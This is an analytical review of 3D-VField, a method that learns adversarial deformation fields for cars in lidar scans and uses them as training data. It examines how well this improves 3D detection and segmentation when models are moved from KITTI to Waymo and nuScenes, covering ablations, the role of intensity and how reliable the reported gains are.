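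In return, the compute-heavy search finishes before training begins, and the resulting fields can be reused. Lehner and colleagues tested how well the fields transfer between detectors using the attack success rate, the share of objects that a detector misses after an adversarial alteration, where a box with an IoU of 0.7 or less counts as a miss. Fields learned against PointPillars had a success rate of 63.4% on PointPillars itself, 54.9% on SECOND and 50.5% on Part-A². The search therefore seems to find weaknesses that are largely common to detectors in general, or that come from the training data they share. Lehner and colleagues then used the same fields to augment the training data for all three detectors.

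### Fooling a segmentation model

A segmentation model has no boxes to suppress, so the search needs another loss. The 2023 paper offers two, both aimed at a frozen Cylinder3D. The untargeted loss for a point $p$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{untargeted}} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \gamma_{p,c}\,\log \rho_{p,c}$$

where $\rho_{p,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$, and $\gamma_{p,c}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. This is the usual training loss with its sign reversed. If the probability of the right class drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the value falls from −0.11 to −2.30. The search does not mind which wrong class takes over, and so it presses on whichever boundary between classes is weakest. It also counts points that the field doesn't touch. Moving the points of a car can pay off because it spoils the prediction for something next to the car.

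The targeted loss pushes towards one chosen class $\hat{c}$ and looks only at the points of the class under attack. For each such point it is, in simplified notation,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{targeted}} = -\log \rho_{p,\hat{c}}$$

If the chosen class is bicycle, raising its probability at a car point from 0.01 to 0.5 lowers this loss from 4.6 to 0.7. Lehner and colleagues added this option because some misclassifications matter more than others on the road. Mistaking a tree trunk for other vegetation will barely change how an autonomous vehicle drives, but mistaking a car for a bicycle may lead it to predict the car's movements wrongly.

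Both kinds of attack have roughly the effect expected from their formulas. The table gives Cylinder3D's IoU for four SemanticKITTI classes when the algorithm alters only cars. When the model labels car points as bicycle, those points add to the union for bicycle but not to the overlap, so a successful attack lowers the IoU of the target class.

| Class | No attack | Untargeted attack | Attack aimed at this class |
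|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 47.2 | 36.8 | 33.1 |
| Motorcycle | 69.1 | 46.5 | 27.5 |
| Truck | 89.0 | 49.2 | 40.4 |
| Other vehicle | 54.4 | 16.8 | 16.4 |

Targeting the motorcycle class makes a large difference, but targeting "other vehicle" makes almost none, presumably because the model already confuses cars with that class so easily that an untargeted search leads to the same error. On one parked car, the field aimed at bicycles made Cylinder3D label part of the car as bicycle and part as vegetation. Lehner and colleagues compare this to a bicycle leaning against a bush, which is common in SemanticKITTI.

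Training on targeted examples can improve segmentation of the targeted class. On SemanticKITTI, Cylinder3D's IoU for bicycles rose from 47.2 to 54.3 when the fields were aimed at bicycles, and its IoU for other vehicles rose by 9 points to 63.8 when the fields were aimed at that class. The average over all classes fell slightly, by 1.6 and 0.2 points respectively, because losses on other classes outweighed the gain.

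### Adding intensity

Cylinder3D also takes each point's intensity as input, so the 2023 method adds a fourth component to every vector, $\mathbf{v} = (x, y, z, \tau)$, where $\tau$ raises or lowers the intensity. Distance weighting smooths these changes across neighbouring points, just as it smooths the shifts. The change can't exceed 0.3 in either direction, and the algorithm clips the resulting intensity to the range from 0 to 1.

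The limit of 0.3 allows large changes in intensity. In SemanticKITTI, cars have the lowest average intensity of any class and traffic signs the highest, and a shift of 0.3 is just enough to raise a car from the car average to the traffic-sign average. It doesn't cover the full range of traffic-sign values, which is one reason the targeted attacks concentrate on other road users.

Most of the drop in IoU comes from changing intensity. Fields that only moved points lowered Cylinder3D's IoU for cars from 96.2 to 86.0 in a version trained without intensity, while fields that changed both position and intensity lowered it from 96.0 to 62.6 in a version trained with intensity. The intensity changes are also the hardest part of the method to justify as realistic. The ray rule follows from how a lidar measures distance, but no comparable rule ties the new intensity to the surface's material, its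 distance or the angle at which the pulse hits it. A smooth change of up to 0.3 could represent different paint or a different make of sensor, but it could equally be a combination that no sensor would return.

### Finding boxes without box labels

SemanticKITTI labels individual points but has no bounding boxes to show where to place the grid. A single field covering the whole scene would avoid this problem, but it would need a very large number of vectors, and too few cars would appear near the distant ones for those vectors to generalise.

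For cars, Lehner and colleagues ran an existing object detector over the training scans and used only the boxes that contained at least one point labelled as car. This takes little work, but it requires a detector already trained on box labels from another dataset.

Detectors were not reliable enough for people, so the algorithm instead draws the smallest box around each person's points that is aligned with the scan's axes. This requires labels that identify which points belong to which person. Axis-aligned boxes fit badly around long objects that stand at an angle. For a whole car of 4.6 by 1.8 m turned by 45°, the box would measure about 4.5 by 4.5 m and cover two and a half times the ground area, so the vectors would lie much further apart on the car. The box also doesn't show which side is the front, so the method uses only six viewing groups for people and applies each field from opposite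 sides as well. When Lehner and colleagues tried axis-aligned boxes on cars, the attack lost most of its effect, and Cylinder3D's IoU for cars fell only to 89.0 instead of 62.6.

### What the fields learn to do

The search has no prescribed method for fooling a model, and it finds quite different fields for the two tasks. Most of the fields for detection pull one corner of the car towards the lidar and push the opposite corner away, so the detector predicts a slightly rotated box.

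Rotation is an efficient way to fail a test based on box overlap. From directly behind, a lidar sees mainly the rear end of a car, which is 1.8 m wide in the reference box. Moving one rear corner 26 cm closer and the other 26 cm further away, within the 30 cm limit, makes the rear look turned by about 16°. If the detector turned an otherwise perfect box by that much, the IoU would drop to about 0.70, the threshold for cars on KITTI. The pattern was clearest where the lidar faces a car from straight ahead or straight behind. At one of the 12 angles, the search instead pushed all four corners away from the sensor, which shifts the whole box backwards.

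In the 2022 results, vectors at the car's front bumper contributed most to the missed detections. Those along the sides contributed little, probably because KITTI contains few cars seen side-on. Vectors at the windows had almost no effect because there are hardly any points there to move.

The segmentation fields mostly lack the pattern. Rotating a car doesn't affect a segmentation score, because a point on a rotated car is still a point on a car. Every point counts separately towards the IoU, so the search must make large parts of the surface look like something else. In the segmentation fields, 7,079 of the 7,104 vectors facing the sensor across the 12 angles grew beyond their random starting size, compared with 6,179 in the detection fields.

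Fields made for one task are weak attacks on the other. Detection fields lowered Cylinder3D's IoU for cars only from 96.2 to 94.5, and segmentation fields had a success rate of 17.2% against PointPillars, about a quarter of the detection fields' rate. Lehner and colleagues suspect that training on many of the feigned rotations teaches a detector to estimate headings more reliably. If so, part of any gain in AP would come from better-aligned boxes and not from recognising unfamiliar cars.

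### Where the altered scans remain unrealistic

Each moved point could have come from a real pulse, but a real lidar might not have been able to record the whole scan. The deformed car covers exactly the same directions from the sensor as the original. A taller car would reflect rays that now pass over the roof, and a longer one, seen from the side, would reflect rays that now pass in front of the bonnet. The method can't create these hits or remove existing ones. It can therefore dent a compact car's door or reshape its bonnet, but it can't turn the car into a pickup truck more than a metre longer. It also doesn't imitate the sparser rows of a 32-beam lidar.

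Some errors come from the boxes. The algorithm moves every point inside a box, and in the segmentation experiments this included a strip of road beside the car. Lehner and colleagues deliberately left the road points in to keep the detection and segmentation fields comparable. Where a predicted box was too small, points along the roof line stayed in place while their neighbours moved. The same example car shows both errors.

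The label is another weakness in the detection experiments. The car's box apparently stays unchanged, even though its visible surface may have moved by up to 30 cm. This is correct for a dent, since a dented car still occupies roughly the same box. But if a field pushes all the visible points back, as happened at one of the viewing angles, the deformed scan looks like a car standing further away, and the old box is wrong.

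### Related methods from 2024 to 2026

Later work alters lidar scans in other ways, often to test models rather than train them. *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) describes an attack that places extra objects at different positions around a target car. It simulates which parts of the car these objects would hide and how a lidar would scan the result. This method also aims for realism, but unlike sliding points along rays, it can change which rays hit the car.

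*Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Point Cloud Segmentation* (2025) alters a simulated dataset, SynLiDAR, to test how tampering with the source data affects domain adaptation. It shifts points more as their distance from the viewpoint increases, because shifts are easier to notice among the dense points nearby than in the sparse outer parts of a scan. 3D-VField uses the same 30 cm limit at every distance because it is meant to imitate differences between cars, which don't depend on where a car is.

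The test framework *LiDAR-SHIELD* (October 2026) still relies on attacks made for each individual scan. Its detection attacks shift each point separately up to a set distance, remove points or inject new ones. It also includes LiDAttack, which needs no access to the model's gradients and finds harmful changes with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and selects candidates. A detector trained on vector fields would face much less regular alterations in this framework than in training.

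*Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (2025) criticises adversarial augmentation in general for producing changes too local to represent a new domain. The objection fits 3D-VField fairly well, since all of its deformations stay within 30 cm of the cars that one sensor recorded in one country. The paper proposes adjusting how sensitive the model is to disturbances during training, rather than changing how examples are made, and uses the Lyapunov exponent, a measure of how quickly small differences grow, to guide the adjustment.

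## Does a stronger attack make better training data?

Stronger attacks did not make better training data in Lehner and colleagues' tests. 3D-VField is weaker than the four older attacks they compared it with. It makes a PointPillars detector miss 63.4% of the cars in KITTI's validation scans, while the older attacks make the same detector miss between 86% and nearly all of them. Yet on Waymo, detectors trained with any of the older attacks did slightly worse than one trained without adversarial augmentation.

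### Four stronger attacks

Three of the four attacks use the same search. The gradient attack shifts each point of a car separately by up to 30 cm. The removal attack deletes the 10% of points that the gradient attack moved furthest, and the generation attack adds 10% more points at those locations and then moves them.

The Chamfer attack works under a different limit. With $X$ for the points of the original car and $X'$ for the altered ones, it minimises

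$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{C}(X',X), \qquad \mathcal{C}(X',X)=\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{x'\in X'}\min_{x\in X}\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

The penalty depends on how far each altered point is from the nearest original point, not from its own starting position. A point can move two metres along a car door with almost no penalty if it ends up close to another point of the original car.

In training, every method altered one randomly chosen car per scan. The table gives the results for PointPillars, using KITTI's "moderate" difficulty level.

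| Alteration used in training | Attack success rate (%) | AP on KITTI | AP on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.11 | 40.86 |
| Gradient shifts | 95.9 | 76.92 | 39.86 |
| Chamfer-limited shifts | 99.8 | 77.05 | 40.54 |
| 10% of points added | 91.6 | 76.39 | 40.55 |
| 10% of points removed | 86.1 | 76.85 | 40.32 |
| 3D-VField | 63.4 | 77.13 | 44.61 |

The success rates are not quite comparable, because Lehner and colleagues ran the older attacks on the validation cars but learned the vector fields only on training cars. They had to do this because the older attacks compute a separate alteration for every car.

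Among the older attacks, strength makes no visible difference. The Chamfer attack fools the detector almost every time and the generation attack fails on one car in twelve, yet they lead to practically the same score on Waymo. Lehner and colleagues argue that an unrecognisable car does not help a detector generalise. That fits the table, but 3D-VField differs from the older attacks in more than strength. The older attacks tailor each alteration to one car and mostly ignore the sensor's rays. They also presumably give the new detector only one altered version of each car, whereas 3D-VField gives it six.

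### Taking the method apart

Ablations, which change or remove one part of a method at a time, come closer to showing which parts matter. The full method learns its fields adversarially, keeps points on their rays, smooths the surface, sorts cars into 12 viewing groups and deforms one car per scan.

| Version of 3D-VField | Attack success rate (%) | AP on KITTI | AP on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.4 | 77.13 | 44.61 |
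| Shifts not learned, all constraints kept | 10.1 | 76.36 | 41.62 |
| Learned, no constraints | 97.7 | 76.82 | 40.95 |
| Learned, ray constraint only | 59.5 | 76.35 | 41.03 |
| 1 viewing group | 55.1 | 77.32 | 40.43 |
| 360 viewing groups | 44.8 | 77.06 | 40.30 |
| Half the cars deformed | 63.4 | 76.31 | 39.60 |
| All cars deformed | 63.4 | 59.30 | 32.84 |

No single ingredient improves the detector much. Compared with ordinary training, unlearned shifts that obey all the constraints add 0.8 points on Waymo, an unconstrained search adds 0.1, and a search with only the ray constraint adds 0.2. The full combination adds 3.75. Most of that gain comes from the smoothing step, which averages over the two nearest vectors instead of using only the closest. This step raises the score from 41.03 to 44.61, although it barely changes the attack success rate and Lehner and colleagues call the visible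 difference subtle. One possible reason is that, without averaging, neighbouring points can jump apart by as much as 60 cm, and a detector may learn to recognise those jumps instead of unusual cars.

The unlearned version is a weaker control than it looks, because Lehner and colleagues do not say how large its shifts were. The search starts from shifts of at most 1 cm and can increase them to 30 cm. If the unlearned shifts stayed near 1 cm, the test can't separate the effect of adversarial shifts from the effect of large ones. Comparing against random smooth shifts of up to 30 cm would have separated them.

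The number of viewing groups matters as much as the smoothing. The whole gain disappears with a single group, because its fields have to suit every angle. It also disappears with 360 groups, because the 3,712 training scans provide only about ten scans per group, so the fields fit a few particular cars and work less well on others.

Deforming more cars does outright harm. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to the detector being trained on too few normal cars, or none. But the American cars in Waymo differ from the German cars in KITTI. If the deformed cars resembled American ones, a detector trained only on them should lose less performance on Waymo than on KITTI. Compared with ordinary training, it lost a similar share on both, about 20% on Waymo and 23% on KITTI. Unchanged labels may also contribute. Many deformation fields make a car look slightly turned but leave its box unchanged,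 so a detector trained only on deformed cars may learn to predict misaligned boxes.

Lehner and colleagues also raised the 30 cm limit to 40 and 60 cm. The success rate rose to 73.3% and 87.1% respectively, and training on the results lowered the AP on KITTI by 1% and 1.7%. They conclude that larger deformations generalise badly. However, they give no Waymo scores for these versions, and a small loss on KITTI is weak evidence of how well they would work on American cars.

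### Hardness or plausible variety

For segmentation, Lehner and colleagues trained Cylinder3D with the same attacks, but also let the attacks change each point's intensity by up to 0.3. In the table, "car IoU under attack" is the score of an ordinary Cylinder3D on altered SemanticKITTI cars, so a low value means a strong attack. The last two columns show results on Waymo after training on those alterations.

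| Alteration used in training | Car IoU under attack | Car IoU on Waymo | mIoU on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.1 | 29.4 |
| Gradient shifts | 11.2 | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| Chamfer-limited shifts | 17.1 | 35.5 | 27.2 |
| 10% of points added | 95.7 | 64.2 | 26.7 |
| 10% of points removed | 95.7 | 70.7 | 24.3 |
| 3D-VField, not learned | 95.8 | 78.8 | 28.9 |
| 3D-VField, no constraints | 28.0 | 69.2 | 30.2 |
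| 3D-VField, ray constraint only | 61.8 | 69.4 | 28.6 |
| 3D-VField, full | 62.6 | 82.4 | 37.7 |

Training on the two strongest attacks made models much worse at segmenting cars, even on SemanticKITTI, where training on gradient shifts cut car IoU from 96.0 to 77.2. Adding or removing a tenth of the points hardly fools a segmentation model, since every point counts equally, and training on these weaker attacks reduced car segmentation less.

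The version with only the ray constraint is as strong an attack as the full method, but it leaves the model slightly worse on cars than ordinary training, so the table is not good evidence that a medium-strength attack works best. The unlearned shifts barely fool the model, yet they deliver about two-thirds of the full method's gain on cars. Their mIoU is just below that of ordinary training.

A deformation can improve how a model segments cars even if it barely fools that model. In a cross-task test, Lehner and colleagues trained Cylinder3D, without intensity, on cars deformed by fields learned against the PointPillars detector. These fields fool Cylinder3D far less than fields learned against Cylinder3D itself, but the two were equally good as training data for cars. On Waymo, car IoU rose from 63.74 to 70.76 with the fields learned against PointPillars and to 70.70 with those learned against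 Cylinder3D.

By contrast, the mIoU fell from 37.39 to 36.28 with the detection fields and rose to 40.36 with the segmentation fields. Nearly half the gap between the two comes from people, whose IoU was 30.71 with the detection fields and 52.73 with the segmentation fields, although both sets of fields were built to deform cars. Hard examples may teach the model to distinguish cars more precisely from other classes. The difference may also be due to chance. Among the models trained with intensity, the Chamfer attack on cars made the segmentation of cars on Waymo much worse but raised the IoU for people there from 6.7 to 20.6, a gain that is hard to explain by anything the model learned about people.

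In the reverse test, PointPillars trained on the segmentation fields showed no such benefit, scoring 40.70 on Waymo against 40.86 with ordinary training. This fits the suspicion of Lehner and colleagues that detectors gain mainly from training on simulated rotations. Together, the results suggest that smooth, plausible variety accounts for much of the benefit to car segmentation, and that adversarial search adds more in detection and perhaps in other classes. None of the experiments varies hardness while holding the size of the shifts fixed, so how much of the benefit comes from variety and how much from adversarial search remains a guess.

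### How firm is the gain?

Neither paper by Lehner and colleagues reports repeated training runs or error bars, so chance variation in the scores has to be estimated indirectly. Excluding versions that deform more than one car per scan, the papers give Waymo scores for ten alternatives to the final detection method: the four older attacks, five of the ablations and the segmentation fields. The attack success rates of these alternatives range from 10% to nearly 100%, but their Waymo scores all fall between 39.86 and 41.62, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If that spread is typical of chance, a gain of 3.75 points is too large to be due to chance.

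Still, a real gain would normally fade as the settings move away from the best ones, whereas this one vanishes with almost every change. The 44.61 in each comparison also seems to come from the same trained detector. SECOND and Part-A² improved with the same fields too, by 1.1 and 6.3 points, which supports these particular fields but doesn't show that a new search would find equally good ones. The attack does appear to vary, since Lehner and colleagues list success rates of 50.3%, 53.0% and 55.1% in different places for what looks like one configuration (a single viewing group, a 20 cm grid and averaging over two vectors). They may have changed a setting that they don't mention, or the search may reach a different result each time.

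The segmentation result is slightly better supported. To test how much the method depends on good boxes, Lehner and colleagues discarded a random 10% of them, learned new fields from the rest and trained a new Cylinder3D. It scored a car IoU of 81.3 and an mIoU of 36.7 on Waymo, close to the original 82.4 and 37.7. This test is the closest either paper comes to repeating a run.

A separate worry is that settings may have been chosen by their results on the target data, which domain generalisation forbids. Lehner and colleagues report Waymo scores for three of the settings they compared: the constraints, the number of viewing groups and the number of deformed cars. They could have made two of these choices from KITTI alone, since the full set of constraints and a single deformed car per scan each scored best there. They compared several other settings only on KITTI, and say they chose the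 20 cm grid by its attack success rate there.

The 12 viewing groups are harder to justify that way. AP on KITTI is slightly higher with one group. The attack's success rate is higher with 12 groups than with one, but they say it is a poor guide to useful training data, and they did not follow it consistently. Summing the three nearest vectors instead of averaging two raised it to 80.3%, but they rejected that option because it made the deformations larger. They call 12 groups "a good balance" in a discussion that includes the Waymo scores, so those scores may have influenced the choice. However, they compared only three options on Waymo, with differences of about 4 points between them, so selection alone would probably not explain the gain.

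### A re-run by another group

*MDT3D* (2023) points out that the original detection tests on driving data covered only cars. *Domain Generalization of 3D Object Detection by Density-Resampling* (Li, Ma and Li, 2023) tested 3D-VField on cars, pedestrians and cyclists with another detector, Voxel R-CNN. The scores below are from *GBlobs* (Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2025), which lists them for the same setup. They appear to come from the Li, Ma and Li test, so they should not count as a second test.

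| Trained on → tested on | Car AP, without → with 3D-VField | Mean AP over three classes, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo → KITTI | 19.27 → 19.37 | 46.79 → 46.31 |
| nuScenes → KITTI | 28.80 → 29.21 | 21.07 → 23.13 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 19.13 → 18.91 | 9.36 → 8.97 |

The method made almost no difference on cars in any of the three. The 2-point rise in the mean from nuScenes to KITTI comes mostly from cyclists and pedestrians.

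This does not directly contradict the original result. None of the three transfers is from KITTI to Waymo, and the IoU threshold for cars was 0.7, stricter than the 0.5 that Lehner and colleagues used on Waymo. From Waymo to KITTI, the detector without 3D-VField scores 66.65 on cars in bird's-eye view and 19.27 in 3D, so most of its errors are in the box's height or vertical position. 3D-VField's shifts along nearly horizontal rays can hardly correct those errors. Li and colleagues were also proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to tune 3D-VField carefully.

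Malić and colleagues do include the transfer from KITTI to Waymo in a separate comparison, but they almost certainly copied the original scores for PointPillars with and without 3D-VField, since theirs match to the last digit. The 3.75-point gain therefore still lacks an independent test on the transfer where it first appeared.

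## Does adversarial augmentation carry a model to new sensors and countries?

Adversarial augmentation helps models recognise cars across sensors and countries, by a modest margin. In tests by Lehner and colleagues, every model trained on German scans recognised cars in American scans better with the full version of 3D-VField than without it. Segmentation scores for other classes also rose on average, but simply ignoring intensity gives almost the same average improvement.

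### Detecting cars on American roads

For the detection test, Lehner and colleagues trained each detector on KITTI's 3,712 training scans and ran it on Waymo's validation set with no further training. They evaluated only car detection and did not give the detectors intensity data. To match KITTI's layout, they cropped the Waymo scans to 70 m ahead of the vehicle and 40 m to either side, and lowered all points and ground-truth boxes by 1.6 m so that the road lay at the same height. The height correction requires a little knowledge of the target domain, but a manufacturer knows how high its lidar is mounted.

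A box counted as correct at an IoU of 0.7 on KITTI and 0.5 on Waymo. The lower threshold allows for much of the difference in car size, because a perfectly centred box can be 20% too small in length, width and height and still pass (0.8³ = 0.51). This is probably one reason why PointPillars without adversarial augmentation scores 40.86 on Waymo here, while Wang and colleagues' detector, trained on German data, scored 12.3 at the stricter threshold.

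| Detector | AP on KITTI, without → with 3D-VField | AP on Waymo, without → with 3D-VField |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 77.11 → 77.13 | 40.86 → 44.61 |
| SECOND | 78.68 → 78.56 | 42.45 → 43.51 |
| Part-A² | 79.16 → 79.26 | 49.76 → 56.08 |

The detectors improved on Waymo with almost no loss of performance on KITTI. Part-A² gained the most of the three, although it was the hardest to fool, so the gains don't simply increase with the strength of the attack. Lehner and colleagues point out that Part-A² predicts where each point lies within a car, so it may rely more on parts such as wheels, which look alike in both countries. SECOND's small gain is harder to interpret because the detector scored lower on KITTI than the software's developers had reported for the same settings.

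Choosing a better detector helped more than augmenting a weaker one. Part-A² without the fields scores 5 points higher than PointPillars with them. The papers give no score for a detector trained on Waymo itself under these conditions, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy the fields recover.

Correcting for the size of American cars also helped more than the fields did. Lehner and colleagues combined their method with the statistical normalisation of Wang and colleagues, which resizes the training cars to the target's average dimensions. Normalisation alone raised PointPillars from 40.86 to 49.27, more than twice the gain from the fields alone, and the two together reached 51.32. The fields therefore added 2.05 points with normalisation, compared with 3.75 without it. Part of their benefit may overlap with that of correcting car size, even though they can't make a car longer.

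### Labelling points in American and Singaporean scans

For segmentation, Lehner and colleagues trained Cylinder3D on SemanticKITTI's 19 classes and tested it on Waymo and nuScenes, again without further training. The datasets define some classes differently, so the scores cover only the 12 classes that match Waymo's and the 8 that match those in nuScenes. The table includes models trained without intensity, and for these the fields only moved points.

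| Cylinder3D, trained on SemanticKITTI | Waymo: mIoU | Waymo: car | Waymo: person | nuScenes: mIoU | nuScenes: car | nuScenes: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With intensity, no fields | 29.43 | 72.10 | 6.69 | 29.97 | 66.04 | 0.00 |
| With intensity, fields | 37.74 | 82.38 | 17.13 | 31.55 | 71.92 | 0.06 |
| Without intensity, no fields | 37.39 | 63.74 | 37.95 | 32.11 | 56.17 | 0.04 |
| Without intensity, fields | 40.36 | 70.70 | 52.73 | 34.30 | 63.13 | 1.02 |

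In the models with intensity, the fields raised the mIoU on Waymo by 8.3 points, but cars contributed only about a tenth of that. The per-class scores in Lehner and colleagues' supplement show that half the gain came from pavements and vegetation, which the fields were not meant to deform. The IoU rose from 42.47 to 74.28 for pavements and from 51.51 to 70.16 for vegetation. It fell slightly for trucks, poles and bicycles.

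The result also depends on boxes that follow each car's heading. When Lehner and colleagues instead used boxes aligned with the axes of the scan, mIoU fell below ordinary training on both datasets, to 28.38 on Waymo and 27.75 on nuScenes. The score for cars on Waymo still improved by 2 points.

### What ignoring intensity does on its own

On Waymo, leaving out intensity raises the ordinary model's mIoU by 96% as much as the fields do, without requiring an attack or altered cars. On average, then, the fields help a model with intensity little more than this simpler change would.

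The fields probably produced their large gains on pavements and vegetation by making the model rely less on intensity. Without intensity, the ordinary model scores 68.74 on pavements and 78.18 on vegetation, so both classes recover as they do with the fields. In a model trained without intensity, the fields lower the pavement score by 4.8 points and raise the vegetation score by only 1.9. They should have helped that model too if the altered car shapes had caused the recovery.

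The results for people follow the same pattern. Fields that deform people raised their IoU on Waymo from 6.69 to 22.22, but fields that make cars resemble bicycles raised it to 23.12, and leaving out intensity raised it to 37.95. The ordinary model's low score on people therefore seems to be due more to intensity than to their shapes.

Cars are the exception, because the ordinary model scores 8.4 points lower on them without intensity. After rescaling, Waymo's intensities tend to be lower than SemanticKITTI's. Cars have low intensities in SemanticKITTI too, so these lower values still fit them, but they fit most other classes less well. That may be why intensity helps the model recognise cars but makes it worse at recognising people and pavements.

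The fields improved car segmentation by 10.3 points when the model used intensity and by 7.0 points when it didn't. The 7.0-point gain is the better measure of what new shapes contribute, because intensity can't have affected it. Without intensity, mIoU rose by 3.0 points, but the people class accounts for two-fifths of that gain, and its scores vary widely between models.

Whether to use intensity along with the fields depends on what the model is for. Cylinder3D did best on cars with both (82.38), but its average was highest with the fields alone (40.36).

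On Waymo, the models with and without the fields perform about equally well close to the sensor, but between 70 and 80 m the car IoU is 32.9 with the fields and 6.7 without them. On SemanticKITTI, they perform similarly at every distance. Distant cars have few points to show their shape, so a model may rely more on intensity to identify them. Intensity mostly falls with distance in SemanticKITTI but rises in Waymo, so distant cars in Waymo may be too bright for the model to recognise.

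### When the intensities are wrong

To test this reliance directly, Lehner and colleagues corrupted the intensity values in the test scans for the two models that use them, without moving any points. Each pair of scores in the table shows training without the fields, then with them.

| Change to the intensities | SemanticKITTI: mIoU | SemanticKITTI: car | Waymo: mIoU | Waymo: car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
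| None | 64.39 → 63.85 | 96.02 → 96.03 | 29.43 → 37.74 | 72.10 → 82.38 |
| All set to 0 | 12.27 → 31.09 | 23.15 → 83.13 | 22.75 → 32.43 | 53.19 → 75.43 |
| Replaced by random values from 0 to 1 | 8.73 → 21.61 | 11.33 → 69.98 | 5.76 → 23.10 | 0.91 → 68.82 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 15.59 → 32.51 | 61.91 → 77.98 | 21.64 → 34.22 | 62.18 → 70.01 |
| Random shift of ±0.3 | 17.54 → 35.93 | 71.99 → 81.06 | 27.05 → 38.71 | 61.96 → 76.21 |
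| Noise between −0.3 and 0.3 added | 41.94 → 54.21 | 92.89 → 95.09 | 32.11 → 41.02 | 70.45 → 81.09 |
| Noise between 0 and 0.3 added | 28.21 → 44.88 | 89.40 → 94.76 | 35.36 → 42.31 | 65.39 → 80.64 |

The model trained with the fields scores higher than the ordinary model under every corruption on both datasets. With random intensities on Waymo, the ordinary model misses almost every car, while the other still reaches an IoU of 68.82. Training changed the intensities of cars by up to 0.3, which is about the size of the changes in the last three rows. Setting every intensity to 0 or to a random value can change it by much more than that, and the model still recognises cars in those cases.

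Most other classes do not. With all intensities set to 0, the augmented model's IoU for people on SemanticKITTI is only 6.77. Its mIoU is 31.09, about half the 59.23 of an ordinary model trained without intensity. Someone who expects a new lidar's intensities to be useless would do better to train without them than to rely on the fields.

One kind of damage, adding random noise between 0 and 0.3 to Waymo's intensities, raises the ordinary model's mIoU from 29.43 to 35.36 without retraining. That is about 70% of the fields' improvement. Lehner and colleagues explain that the noise lifts Waymo's low values closer to those of SemanticKITTI. Choosing this correction because Waymo's values are low uses information about the target, which makes it domain adaptation. The fields do more than make up for a shift in average intensity, since with the noise added they still raise mIoU another 7 points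 to 42.31, the highest in any of these tests on Waymo.

The unaltered Waymo scans are a more realistic test than these corruptions, none of which behaves much like a different lidar. A new sensor changes intensities according to material, distance and angle, whereas random noise alters neighbouring points on the same door by different amounts. Comparing against a model trained with random intensity changes of up to 0.3 would have shown whether the adversarial search matters here or any variation in intensity would be enough.

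### Why nuScenes gains less

With intensity, the fields raised the mIoU by only 1.6 points on nuScenes, compared with 8.3 on Waymo. Lehner and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the poor starting point, since an ordinary Cylinder3D trained on dense scans finds hardly any people or bicycles in the sparse nuScenes scans.

The fields may add to the problem, because sliding points along their rays can't imitate a lidar with half the beams. If the beams are evenly spaced, a person 1.7 m tall and 20 m away gets about eleven rows of points in KITTI and three or four in nuScenes. Cylinder3D scores almost zero on people in nuScenes with or without intensity, so intensity can't be the main reason it misses them. With the fields, its IoU on people is 1.02 at most.

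A test by Lehner and colleagues also fits this hypothesis. They removed a random 10% of the points inside the car boxes of KITTI's validation scans. PointPillars fell from an AP of 77.11 to 70.51 when trained without the fields, and from 77.13 to 71.45 when trained with them. The fields therefore reduced the drop by less than 1 point, even though removing these points is much milder than removing every second beam.

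The other result comes from a comparison with *Complete & Label*, a domain adaptation method that Yi, Gong and Funkhouser published in 2021. The method reconstructs the surface beneath a point cloud and uses that surface to transfer labels between lidars, so it directly addresses differences in beam pattern. Lehner and colleagues used the same classes and left out intensity.

| Method | Waymo, 2 classes: mIoU | nuScenes, 10 classes: mIoU |
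|---|---|---|
| *Complete & Label*, before → after | 46.3 → 52.0 | 27.9 → 31.6 |
| Cylinder3D, without → with fields | 51.8 → 63.4 | 25.8 → 28.0 |

The fields gained more on Waymo, and surface reconstruction gained more on nuScenes, where the beams differ most. The comparison is loose, because the two methods started from different models and *Complete & Label* trained on only 10 classes. The Waymo score also covers only two classes, so people make up half of it. Judging by the IoU for people in the earlier test, they probably supplied nearly two-thirds of the 11.6 points the fields gained on Waymo.

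But cars don't fit the hypothesis so well. Without intensity, the fields raised the car IoU by 6.96 points on both Waymo and nuScenes. The exact match is a coincidence, but sparse scans clearly didn't stop the method from helping with cars. The average gains without intensity are also close, at 3.0 points on Waymo and 2.2 on nuScenes. Most of the contrast between the two datasets appears only in the models that use intensity. The ordinary model gains 8.0 points on Waymo when it ignores intensity but only 2.1 on nuScenes, so the fields had less damage from intensity to repair on nuScenes. Missing beams explain why people and bicycles stay near zero better than they explain the smaller average gain.

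The average gain on nuScenes may not be real. It shrank from 1.6 points to 0.5 when Lehner and colleagues discarded a tenth of the boxes and trained again. Three sets of fields made cars resemble another class, and a fourth deformed people. Of these four, only the set aimed at bicycles beat ordinary training on nuScenes, by 0.1 points. The gain on cars is more reliable, at 5.9 points with all the boxes and 4.0 with a tenth of them missing.

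### Sensor, country or labels?

None of these transfers isolates the effect of the sensor. Going from KITTI to Waymo simultaneously changes the lidar, the cars, the street layout and the labelling conventions. Waymo and nuScenes also contain rain and night scenes, and part of nuScenes comes from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. An improvement on Waymo shows that a model handles the combined changes better, but not which of them became easier for it.

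Moving from KITTI to Waymo is a fairly mild test of new sensors, because Waymo's roof lidar has as many beams as KITTI's. Moving to nuScenes halves the number of beams, but Lehner and colleagues tried that only for segmentation. All their detection scores on foreign roads therefore come from a target with more points per scan than the source, which is easier for a detector than the reverse.

Some of the apparent sensor gap comes from how people processed the data. Lehner and colleagues could not establish how the makers of SemanticKITTI and nuScenes had scaled their intensities. They scaled Waymo's raw values with tanh, which maps 1 to 0.76 and 3 to 0.995. Another function would have produced different intensities from the same lidar, and probably a different score for the ordinary model. Since so much of the improvement on Waymo depends on intensity, the choice of function may partly explain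 the size of that improvement.

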